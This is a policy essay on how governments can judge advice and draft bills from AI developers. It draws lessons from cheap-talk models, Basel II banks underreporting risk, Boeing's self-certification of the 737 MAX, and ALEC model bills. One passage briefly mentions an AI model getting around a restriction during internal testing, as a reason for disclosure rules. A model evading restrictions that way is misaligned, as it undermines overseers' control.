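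All these advisers already have their information. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) study how to get advisers to look for it. In their model, searching for evidence for a policy and searching for evidence against it each take effort, and the government can base rewards only on the final decision. An investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides doesn't change the decision, and so earns no more than one who finds nothing. It can therefore be cheaper to hire two advocates and reward each when its side wins. An advocate may hide evidence that hurts its case, but its opponent has a reason to look for that evidence.

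Developers already pay economists, researchers and consultants to find evidence for their side. Tran and colleagues found that universities and civil society groups supply plenty of published evidence, but these groups usually can't test an unreleased model or see a company's costs. A government that wants an equally well-equipped group to challenge the developers may have to fund one.

### Where developers agree and where they split

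In March 2025, several developers sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025), published in Fortune, compared four of them. OpenAI and Google both wanted national policy to override state AI laws, but OpenAI proposed a voluntary framework, while Google was open to federal rules for specific uses of AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all asked for faster permits for transmission lines.

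Two of these roadmaps endorse preemption and three endorse faster permits. Preemption would spare both OpenAI and Google the cost of complying with many different state laws, so Google's support for it adds little to OpenAI's. Officials who want the opposing case need to ask people who would lose by preemption, such as state legislators.

Developers' positions on preemption have since diverged. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic told Congress to leave state rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Officials can now ask each company what is wrong with the other's conditions, and should learn more from the answers than from asking whether a single national standard would be convenient.

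The developers already disagreed about chip exports in 2025. The Biden administration had just issued its AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers with different limits on imports of US AI chips. Google objected that the rule burdened American cloud companies. Microsoft and OpenAI wanted more countries in the top tier. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on the second tier and a ban on sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China.

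This is closer to Krishna and Morgan's useful case. Google sells cloud computing and can explain what the controls cost. Anthropic has a reason to look for gaps in the controls, and it would also benefit if the controls slowed its Chinese competitors. In July 2026 it called for tighter controls, arguing that those competitors were catching up through unauthorized distillation, or training on another company's model outputs (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

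A government can't count on such disagreements lasting. OpenAI had stopped pushing for controls on chips for China by October 2026, according to aides and lobbyists who spoke to Politico (covered in Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*). Officials can't tell from its silence whether OpenAI changed its mind about the policy or decided the argument wasn't worth having. Either way, they have one fewer company with a reason to answer Nvidia's arguments.

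### Proposals that cost their author something

A developer that wants more money is easier to believe when it recommends less. In the data center example, "small" was the more informative message. It left officials with a range 0.3 wide and an expected squared error of 0.0075, compared with a range 0.7 wide and an error of 0.041 for "large".

The same reasoning applies to safety proposals. Suppose officials think there is a 50 percent chance that compulsory evaluation of AI models would make the public safer. A developer that would profit from the policy might endorse it 90 percent of the time if it works and 80 percent of the time if it doesn't. Its endorsement should raise the officials' estimate only to 53 percent. A developer that would lose money might endorse the policy 30 percent of the time if it works, because it is worried about its own technology, and 5 percent of the time if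 it doesn't. That endorsement should raise the estimate to 86 percent. These percentages are invented, but they show that the strength of an endorsement as evidence depends on how many times more likely the developer is to endorse a policy that works than one that doesn't.

A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks from their models. The bill put Anthropic at odds with other big technology companies, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Any developer that supports such a bill accepts a recurring expense and the risk of an embarrassing report, so its support deserves more weight than a request for subsidies.

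But the expense may fall harder on the developer's rivals. A $10 million audit takes 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion and 10 percent for one earning $100 million, so the larger company could benefit overall from supporting it. Rules can also suit one business model better than another. In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied accusations that the company had lobbied to ban open-weights models, which anyone can download and run (Chen 2026, *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*). His denial may well be accurate, but the accusation was plausible to competitors because Anthropic sells access to models it keeps on controlled servers, so a ban would do little harm to its business and remove some of its competition.

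Competitors are often the best people to ask about a developer's policy proposals. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares recent calls for regulation from five large companies and notes pushback from some competitors. Those competitors are also self-interested, but where their interests conflict with the developer's, officials can use one company's claims to test another's.

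A costly proposal can also mislead a government when it heads off a stricter law. Suppose a weak law would cost a developer $2 million a year and a strong one $10 million. If the developer thinks the strong law has a 40 percent chance of passing, its expected cost is $4 million a year. Proposing the weak law saves the developer money if that ends the debate, even though the proposal looks like a sacrifice compared with no law.

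OpenAI's March 2025 offer of model testing in return for relief from state laws fits this pattern. Meyer pointed out that OpenAI and most other leading developers had already volunteered for such testing under President Biden, and that more than 700 state AI bills were in circulation. So OpenAI was offering something it had already promised in exchange for protection from much less predictable rules.

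A good reputation makes an adviser's stake harder to notice. People had long seen Anthropic as the developer that promoted safety, but its draft bill put it on the defensive in October 2026, as Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. Officials should compare any such bill, whoever writes it, with the law they would otherwise expect to pass.

Some sacrifices show only how strongly a company holds a position. In September 2026 Anthropic quit the Information Technology Industry Council, a major Washington trade association, in a dispute over chips and national security (Curi, 2026, *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*). Giving up an ally in Washington suggests that Anthropic means what it says about export controls. But its reasons could be commercial, security-related or both, and its departure is weak evidence that the controls work.

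### Where the models fit roadmaps badly

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows the adviser's bias exactly, but officials reading a roadmap have to guess at it and may not even be sure of its direction. OpenAI supports several state safety laws, and its chief strategist calls the state-by-state route "reverse federalism". But its president helps fund a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that wants to preempt state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. Officials could not work out a single value for OpenAI's bias, b, from these positions.

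The models also assume that advisers know the truth. Developers know their own costs and test results, but nobody knows what AI will add to Australia's economy in 2030. A developer's estimate on such questions is partly a guess, and it will still be uncertain after a government corrects for the developer's bias.

The same assumption makes Krishna and Morgan's result on similar advisers too pessimistic for real consultations. They acknowledge that real experts have different information, which can make a second opinion worthwhile. If OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their own models could break into widely used software, the second report would be useful even if both companies wanted the government to spend more on cyber defense.

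In most of these models, advisers speak only once. Developers return every year, often to the same officials, and a false claim can lose them access or credibility later. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines cases between cheap talk and information an adviser can't falsify, which probably describe roadmaps better than either extreme. But the deterrent is weak for a forecast about 2035, because the people who wrote it may have changed jobs by the time anyone can check it.

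Unlike the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model, a government can partly commit in advance to how it will respond to advice. Wolitzky notes that such commitments make more outcomes possible. For instance, officials could announce before a consultation that they will disregard any economic estimate submitted without its workings.

In these models, advice affects a decision only by changing what the listener believes. But a government might also adopt a developer's proposal because it brings political support or saves staff time, without learning anything from it.

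Finally, the listener in each model knows its goals and its options. A government starting work on an AI strategy may be unsure of both. Correcting for a developer's bias about how much to spend on data centers won't help the government find an option that the roadmap left out.

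## What has happened where regulators relied on industry's expertise?

A roadmap is advice that a government can ignore. Bank supervisors and aviation regulators relied on industry more heavily, letting companies do part of the regulator's work because the companies knew their loans and aircraft best. Economists and investigators later obtained records that showed the results.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

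A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses when borrowers default. Owners usually want to put up as little as the rules allow. Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, sorted assets into groups with fixed risk weights from 0 to 100 percent, and corporate loans carried a weight of 100 percent. At the agreement's minimum ratio of 8 percent, a €1 million corporate loan needed €80,000 of capital, whether the borrower was thriving or close to bankruptcy.

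Regulators designed Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, to fix this. Banks could now use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default within the next year. A lower estimate meant a lower risk weight. At a weight of 50 percent, a €1 million loan needed only €40,000 of capital. Supervisors had to approve the models, but the banks designed and calibrated them. Many banks ended up with more than 100 models containing thousands of parameters.

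In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) used loan records from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to check the estimates against what borrowers did. They couldn't simply compare banks that used their own models with banks that kept the fixed weights, because only very large banks found the new approach worth its compliance costs, and large banks differ from small ones in many other ways.

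They found a better comparison inside the large banks. These banks switched one loan portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the model for each, and the process took years. In the meantime, the capital charge depended on the bank's own estimate of the probability of default for some loans but not others, though the bank made that estimate for both.

Suppose a company had borrowed from two of these banks. One bank held its loan in an approved portfolio and the other in a portfolio still awaiting approval. Both were estimating the company's chance of default over the same year, so their estimates should have been similar. But only the first bank could hold less capital by giving a low estimate.

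The banks that stood to gain from lower estimates did report them. Loans in approved portfolios had lower estimated default probabilities and lower risk weights than loans in portfolios awaiting approval, yet they defaulted more often and lost more money. Overall, the estimates used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. The pattern held in every year up to 2012, through a downturn and a recovery, so the financial crisis alone doesn't explain it.

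The banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and charged borrowers for it. This is the strongest evidence that the underestimates were not just the result of poor models. But a bank can also charge more where it faces little competition, so Behn and colleagues tested whether the errors were larger where underreporting saved more capital. Under the capital formula, slightly lowering the estimated chance of default saves much more capital on a loan that already looks safe than on one that looks risky, and the errors were largest on the safe-looking loans. They were also larger under a version of the rules that let banks estimate the size of their losses as well as the chance of default.

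Banks had generally started with models for the portfolios they knew best and had the most data on. Those models should have been the most accurate, so the comparison may understate the problem. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) conclude that banks "systematically underreported risk", and that banks with more to gain underreported it more.

The new rules also helped the large banks compete. Their capital charges fell, and they increased lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that kept the fixed weights. To get the same advantage, a small bank would have had to pay for a risk management system that supervisors would certify. An AI safety rule that only the largest developers can afford to comply with could also help them compete, even if every developer supports it.

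This is one country's experience, and it doesn't prove that anyone falsified a model. With thousands of parameters to set, a bank's staff could make a long series of defensible choices that all lowered the capital charge, and a supervisor would find that hard to detect. Adding a percentage point to every estimate wouldn't be a lasting fix, because banks could lower their estimates in response, just as the developer in the data center example raises its number when officials discount it.

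Behn and colleagues argue for simpler rules. But fixed risk weights give banks a reason to choose riskier corporate loans, which pay more interest and carry the same capital charge.

### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every US aircraft design before the manufacturer can sell it. The law allows the FAA to delegate some of this work to qualified outsiders, including the manufacturer's own employees, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. Under its current program, created in 2005, the FAA authorizes a company to run a unit of "authorized representatives", company employees who decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules.

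The program was meant to free FAA engineers from well-understood and low-risk designs so that they could concentrate on critical or novel ones. In practice, Boeing got much more of the work. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91. According to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the delegated work included the plans for the flight controls and stabilizer, which covered new software called MCAS.

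Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and placed them differently, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. MCAS compensated by automatically pushing the nose down. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors on the outside of the fuselage.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died. On March 10, 2019, the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157.

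### What did not reach the FAA

Boeing had some of the relevant facts years earlier. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but no rule required them to tell the FAA, and House staff found no evidence that any of them did.

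In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, emphasizing it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative, whose job was to act for the FAA, accepted the plan.

Other representatives did see the danger. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 one raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, but didn't tell the FAA. These problems contributed to the crashes.

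In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. House staff couldn't tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but key certification engineers did not, according to *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2020). The article covered an inquiry by the Transportation Department's inspector general, who found that Boeing hadn't sent the FAA documents detailing the change. Boeing mentioned the change in briefings but played down its importance, according to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). The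 FAA's own offices should have shared what they knew with each other.

Gates also reports that the FAA relied on manufacturers to say which changes from an earlier model were significant. Boeing didn't list MCAS, so FAA reviewers didn't focus on it. That omission probably did more harm than any one missing document, because it affected which documents FAA engineers thought to ask for.

FAA engineers began asking detailed questions in January 2019, nearly 20 months after the MAX entered service. They concluded that an independent reviewer couldn't have fully understood MCAS from the safety assessment Boeing supplied. FAA managers were still reviewing that conclusion when the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed.

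### What investigators found and what Congress changed

The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames both Boeing and the FAA and attributes the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. It documents cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor, including one about lightning protection on the 787. It also cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the authorized representatives who responded had perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

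This evidence meets some parts of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture better than others. Congress made safety the FAA's mission, so the public interest is clear enough. The 2013 minutes show that Boeing employees deliberately tried to reduce scrutiny, and the cases in which managers overruled engineers show the FAA siding with the company. The evidence that Boeing caused the FAA to delegate so much is weaker, because Congress had authorized delegation and the agency was short of staff. Industry did help shape the program. In 2012 a Boeing employee co-chaired a committee on certification, and the FAA later drew on its recommendations when it planned to expand delegation. But the reorganization that followed took effect only in July 2017, after the FAA had approved the MAX.

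The Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a milder conclusion in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, published in February 2021. The report found that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance didn't deal adequately with new technology in old aircraft models and nothing ensured that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. Republican leaders on the House committee had made a similar point the year before, saying in a statement carried by Air Freight News that the FAA had followed its process and that some of the assumptions behind its decisions needed to be re-examined.

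This is a defense of the people involved more than of the system. If Boeing could follow the rules and still keep a dangerous change from getting proper attention, better enforcement of those rules wouldn't have been enough.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It strengthened the FAA's oversight powers and, as Fierce Electronics reported, allowed larger fines for manufacturers that put undue pressure on authorized representatives. But it did not significantly change the use of manufacturers' employees, according to The Independent's *Federal watchdog blasts FAA over certification of Boeing jet*. The FAA had already shown that it could take work back from them when necessary. When it recertified the MAX in 2020, it made the compliance findings itself, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site.

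The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021. The FAA accepted them all and planned to finish by the end of 2025, but two were still open in mid-2026. One of those was to update the rule for new technology in existing aircraft models, where MCAS had exposed a gap.

In a 2024 report, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*, the inspector general also judged the FAA's handling of Boeing's manufacturing problems ineffective. Manufacturing is separate from design approval, so this finding doesn't cover the whole reform. But it suggests that the FAA was still struggling to oversee Boeing nearly four years after Congress acted.

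### The case for delegation

Aviation authorities around the world delegate work to manufacturers for good reasons. Manufacturers' engineers know their own systems better than any inspector could, and the FAA doesn't have enough staff to replace them. Gates reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, while the Boeing unit that acted for the agency had about 1,500. To do all that work itself, the office might have had to grow roughly thirtyfold, and many of the people qualified for the new jobs would have already worked for Boeing.

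The safety record was also excellent. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger fatality, while there were more than 10 million US commercial flights a year. The FAA said the fatality rate had fallen by 95 percent over 20 years. Delegation is clearly compatible with very safe flying, since it was widespread during this period. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

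However, the record can't show how much delegation contributed, because aviation was getting safer for many reasons at once. It also covers only US airlines. In May 2019, after both 737 MAX crashes, the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told foreign regulators that there had been one fatality in ten years. This was true because the two aircraft that crashed, killing 346 people, belonged to Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines. A government that judged delegation by this figure would have seen no sign of trouble.

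The staffing argument has a weakness too, because an agency with too few people to do the work may also have too few to check it. In 2015, unions told congressional auditors that the FAA already had too few inspectors and engineers to oversee its existing representatives. Unions have an interest in more government jobs, but an independent audit by the inspector general that year found much the same problem. The audit concluded that the FAA had no good way to work out how many staff it needed, and that its oversight often turned up paperwork errors rather than serious safety problems.

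Delegation therefore seems defensible for routine work if the regulator itself decides what counts as new or dangerous and has enough experts of its own to question industry's answers. In the MAX case, the FAA largely left that decision to Boeing and had too few experts.

### What developers know that governments don't

AI developers don't hold delegated powers like Boeing's, but governments depend on them for similar facts.

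Outsiders can learn a lot about an AI model once it is on sale. Anyone with an account can measure how well it answers questions, try to get it to give dangerous instructions, and publish the results so that others can repeat the tests. If the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), researchers can run it on their own computers, study its internal workings and test whether further training removes its safeguards.

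Outsiders can't test a model the developer hasn't released unless the developer lets them in. Developers may use such a model themselves for some time before launch, and any harm it did inside the company would come before outsiders could test it. Developers also know what data and how much computing power they used in training, what went wrong and which versions they abandoned. They see internal incidents, such as a model getting around a restriction during a test, which outsiders usually learn about only if the company reports them or an employee speaks up. Developers also have the full results of their safety tests, while a published report may leave out some tests or cover only the version that did best.

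The Boeing case suggests that the most worrying of these gaps concerns who decides when an updated AI model is different enough to need a full set of safety tests. If a government leaves this decision to a developer that updates its models frequently, the government repeats the FAA's mistake with MCAS, and the developer has the same commercial reason as Boeing did to call a change minor.

The 2012 simulator test shows how silence can mislead officials who don't know a test took place. Boeing's representatives broke no disclosure rule by keeping quiet, which strengthens the case for making developers list every safety test they run.

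Behn and colleagues' method is harder to copy. They could compare predictions with outcomes because thousands of loans had already gone well or badly. There is no such record for the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks address, and no government would want to wait for one. But they also compared the banks' reports with the interest rates the banks charged, and that approach may carry over. The rates reflected risk more accurately than the reports did because the banks stood to lose their own money by underpricing it. Officials could likewise compare what a developer tells them about a model with the developer's own decisions, such as whether to let its staff use the model freely, or with what it tells its insurers.

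Testing institutes and outside evaluators working inside companies can narrow the gap, but access to a developer's files wouldn't close it completely, because AI developers can't fully explain why their own models behave as they do. Boeing's engineers, by contrast, knew how MCAS worked.

### Do companies bury officials in evidence?

Wagner's theory of information capture is about industry overwhelming the government with paperwork, which is different from knowing more than the government does. The public comments that Tran and colleagues studied are one place to look for this. They checked a language model's accuracy against documents they had marked up by hand, then used it to extract the sources each comment cited.

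Businesses submitted 709 of the 2,664 comments, more than any other group. The table shows how far their evidence fell short of other organizations'. The first column of figures is adjusted for comment length, while the other two are unadjusted and cover only research articles.

| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to businesses | Share of cited research that was its own | Share of that own research not yet peer reviewed |
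|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1.0 | 15.6% | 64.1% |
| Trade bodies and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.6% | 28.6% (2 of 7) |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 13.7% | 48.6% |
| Universities | 2.4 | 40.3% | 38.5% |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. But trade bodies, many of which represent the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses and government sources at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labor in which companies make informal arguments and their associations supply the legal material.

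They had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as researchers had found in food companies' submissions on public health. After statistical correction, however, no group was significantly more likely than another to cite itself. Slightly more than half of the commenters did so at least once, but 38 organizations produced 55 percent of all the self-citations. Thirteen of the organizations were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade bodies. Tran and colleagues say in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, but in their own figures universities do so far more.

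Preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review, made up 42 percent of all citations to research. The groups didn't differ reliably here either, and 43.5 percent of the preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed outlet. In a fast-moving field, a ban on preprints would exclude much of the useful evidence. It is more concerning that when companies cited their own papers, nearly two-thirds of the citations (75 of 117) were to work that hadn't been through peer review. The sample is small, and Tran and colleagues offer this finding as a lead for further study.

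The totals before adjusting for length are also evidence against information capture. They matter because a company could swamp an agency simply by writing more, which is part of what Wagner worries about, and adjusting for length removes that effect. Among the research works that the team checked for self-citation, civil society groups had cited 1,302 and universities 1,146, compared with 748 for businesses and 443 for trade bodies.

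Tran and colleagues counted citations without examining how commenters used them, so a source cited as proof counts the same as one the commenter attacks. They couldn't say what was on the many cited websites, which range from technical reports to company blogs. They also left out supplementary attachments, where a company might put its bulkiest material, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment and most of the extras were duplicates or background documents.

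A short list of sources can even be a sign of expertise asymmetry. A university has to cite published work to persuade an agency, and officials can look that work up. A developer can instead refer to what it has seen in its own models, which officials often can't check and which doesn't add to the number of sources cited.

This evidence doesn't cover private channels. Tran and colleagues note that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. A company with easy access to a minister has less need to put its best evidence in a public comment, so a company that submits thin comments may have little influence or may use its influence elsewhere. In Boeing's case, the important exchanges were in internal meetings, emails and briefings. House staff pieced them together after both aircraft had crashed, using whistleblowers, interviews and about 600,000 pages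 of records.

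## What happens when industry drafts the law?

Banks and Boeing gave their regulators estimates and technical judgments. Companies also give legislators finished bills, and some pass almost word for word. A draft bill can shape policy without changing anyone's mind, because much of its appeal to busy lawmakers is that it saves them work.

### From model bill to statute

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings US state legislators and companies together to write model bills. One of these, the Asbestos Transparency Act, would require people with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, to seek money from compensation trusts before suing a company whose product might have made them ill. That can take months or even a year, and many patients die within a year of diagnosis. Their families can still sue, but for far less money.

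In 2017, Jerry Sonnenberg, a Republican state senator in Colorado, introduced the bill at the urging of an insurer-backed group that wanted to limit lawsuits. At the hearing, he left the explaining to people he called "my experts". One of them, the lawyer Mark Behrens, co-chaired ALEC's civil justice task force and was a paid consultant to an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. Sonnenberg later said he hadn't known about the Chamber connection. Behrens, who had testified for ALEC's asbestos legislation in at least 13 states, said he had to be credible whoever he represented.

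Colorado rejected the bill twice, but legislators have introduced it in at least 32 states since 2012, and 12 have passed it. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, uncovered this history in 2019 together with two newspapers, USA Today and the Arizona Republic.

Companies paid ALEC between $7,000 and $25,000 a year and legislators paid $50 (Hertel-Fernandez 2014, *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*). ALEC says legislators have the final say over its bills, but the New York Times found from meeting minutes that corporate members sometimes killed drafts that most legislators present wanted. ALEC also answers research requests and finds witnesses. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a legislator he took ideas home from its meetings and would "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

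Lobbyists in Washington offer much the same service. In NHPR's *When Lobbyists Literally Write The Bill* (2013), Lee Drutman, a researcher who had worked on banking policy in Congress, described how lobbyists supply a bill's text, write the talking points and help recruit co-sponsors. Sometimes they only want an amendment, which can be as short as the word "not".

A legislature's own lawyers won't necessarily filter text written by outside groups. In 2017 the office of the speaker of Wisconsin's Assembly sent the nonpartisan drafting staff a model bill on campus speech from the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, and asked for a bill "drafted as stated". The bill didn't pass, but Wisconsin put its ideas into new university rules.

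### Free labor for allies

Lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, which would make little sense if they were trying to buy votes or change minds. The evidence that money buys votes is also mixed. In one careful study of farm bills, the apparent price of a vote was only an extra $180 in campaign contributions in 1985 and $130 in 1990.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offers a different explanation. Legislators care about many issues but have too few staff to work on them all. A lobbyist who specializes in one issue gives an allied legislator free research, political intelligence and labor, so the legislator gets more done.

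Suppose a senator's office spends a quarter of its staff time on AI safety. An AI safety lobbyist saves the staff eight hours by writing a speech the senator was going to give anyway. If the office's priorities stay the same, only two of those hours go to AI safety. In an office that already spends three-quarters of its time on AI safety, six would. So the lobbyist gets more from helping the offices that already spend the most time on the issue.

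Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying works more like a matching grant. A lobbyist can't introduce a bill or bargain with other members, so the help is useful only if the office puts in time as well. Suppose a senator's staff have 40 hours and spend ten of them on an AI bill. If a lobbyist matches each of those ten hours with an hour of help, the bill gets 20 hours of work. Because each staff hour on AI now produces twice as much, the office may decide to put in 15, which leaves 25 for everything else instead of 30. The AI bill has moved ahead and other work has lost a sixth of its staff time, even though the senator hasn't changed her mind about anything.

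They offered several predictions for others to test. Lobbyists would leave opponents alone and seldom approach the undecided. They would favor committee leaders, who have better staff and more control over the agenda. Legislators would welcome like-minded public-interest groups that have no money or votes to offer, because those groups can also supply research and labor. Hall and Miler (2008) apply the idea to what happens after a law passes. They argue that lobbyists also subsidize legislators who challenge an agency's decisions, work that legislators otherwise have little capacity or incentive to do.

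A finished bill, such as the one Anthropic took to Congress in 2026, saves legislators the work of drafting one, and it is most useful to members who already favor such a law.

### Which legislators use business's bills

Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist, tested whether ALEC is most successful at getting its model bills enacted where legislators are short of time and help. He obtained an internal ALEC scorecard for 1995 that listed 231 enactments of these bills, and combined it with a survey of state legislators from the same year. The scorecard covered 49 states, since Kentucky's legislature wasn't in session. Virginia passed 21 of the bills, while the median state passed three.

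He compared the time legislators said they spent on policy with the time they spent on campaigning, casework and other constituency business. With other factors held constant, his model predicts about 14 ALEC enactments in the state whose legislators gave policy the smallest share of their time and about two in the state where they gave it the largest. Politics mattered less, with eight enactments predicted for the most conservative state government and three for the most liberal.

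He then looked at 1,236 legislators in ten states. Just over half had written or sponsored at least one ALEC bill that year, including about 36 percent of those who weren't Republicans. Members with no committee leadership post, who usually have less staff help, took about 17 percent of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7 percent for members with three or more posts.

Hertel-Fernandez also argues that conservatism magnifies the effect of scarce resources. Among the most conservative legislators, the predicted share falls from 35 percent to 10 percent as leadership posts increase, while he found no detectable difference among the most liberal. This evidence is weaker because the term that tests for magnification is statistically indistinguishable from zero in both of his analyses. The wider gap may just mean that conservatives started from a higher level.

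ALEC compiled the scorecard, which covers a single year. Hertel-Fernandez checked the ten states and matched nearly all of the listed proposals to real legislation. He acknowledges that he can't show what the same legislators would have done with more staff, but some of them gave the same explanation he did. Gene Whisnant, a part-time legislator in Oregon, called ALEC "a great resource". His staff consisted of his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week outside the legislative session.

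### Counting copies

Later researchers used computers to compare the texts of bills. USA Today and the Arizona Republic compared nearly a million bills from eight years in the 50 states and Congress with known model bills. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared state bills with nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from one business lobbying group. The table shows their totals beside ALEC's own claim for 2009.

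| Who counted | Period | What counted | Introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALEC | 2009 | Bills ALEC said drew on its proposals | 826 | 115 | 14% |
| Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin | 1995–2013 | Bills that shared wording or underlying concepts | 10,370 | 1,573 | 15% |
| USA Today and the Arizona Republic | Eight years to about 2018 | Bills copied almost entirely | At least 10,000 | More than 2,100 | About 21% |

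The last row amounts to about 1 percent of the bills the newspapers examined. Their method missed any bill that took an idea and reworded it, so the true number is higher. These figures also can't show whether copying helps a bill pass, because they don't include the success rate of similar bills that legislators wrote themselves.

More than 4,000 of the copied bills the newspapers found benefited industry. Reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills, and half knew they had used a model bill. Another 20 didn't know where the bill came from or said they had written at least part of it. Thomas Murt of Pennsylvania, the legislator with the most copied bills in the country, had put his name to 72, and 13 of them became law. He said he'd had no way of knowing they were copied. Pennsylvania's House members recruit co-sponsors with short memos that leave out the bill's text and its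 author.

Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) asked which legislatures copy most in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*. They collected nearly 400 laws on 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014, and scored each law against the most similar one another state had already passed. Their measure, cosine similarity, compares how often each word appears. Suppose one text uses "developer" three times and "report" four times, and another uses "developer" four times and "report" three times. Multiplying the two counts for each word and adding the products gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each text has a length of 5, the square root of 3² + 4². Dividing 24 by the product of the lengths gives 24/25, or 96 on a scale of 0 to 100. If the second text had instead used "developer" three times and "disclose" four times, the score would be 36, although the meaning would have barely changed.

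Legislatures with more staff, longer sessions and higher salaries copied less. The predicted score was about 21 points lower for California's legislature, the most professional, than for New Hampshire's, the least. Spending on staff seemed to matter most, but that result lost statistical significance under a method with less restrictive assumptions, and the researchers call it suggestive. Scores were about nine points higher for policies on which an interest group had circulated a model bill.

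The scores measure copying between states, and the copied text may have originated in a model bill or in another legislature's own work. An LSE article (2015) reported that, on two policies, state legislators tended to start from interest groups' model bills rather than from other states' experiments.

A law can also score high despite an important change. Oklahoma's 2011 "stand your ground" law, which protects people who use deadly force in self-defense, scored 88 against Florida's 2005 law, even though Oklahoma had extended the protection to people at work.

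AI law might be an exception to the pattern that legislatures with more resources rewrite more. Hansen and Jansa (2021), in *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures*, studied 18 policies and again found this pattern on average, but poorly resourced legislatures rewrote complex policies about as much as the others did. Frontier AI rules are complex, so a poorly resourced legislature might rewrite them more than the earlier results suggest.

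### Swaps, data protection and privacy

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to make banks safer. Section 716 of the act would have required banks with federally insured deposits to move certain swaps into separate, uninsured units. Swaps are contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like a commodity price or a borrower's default. In 2013 a House bill proposed to exempt most of the affected swaps.

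The New York Times and Mother Jones obtained draft language that Citigroup's lobbyists offered to lawmakers. Seventy of the House bill's 85 lines reflected that draft. Lawmakers copied two paragraphs almost word for word, making two words plural. The House passed the bill by 292 to 122 on October 30, 2013, but it seemed to have little chance in the Senate.

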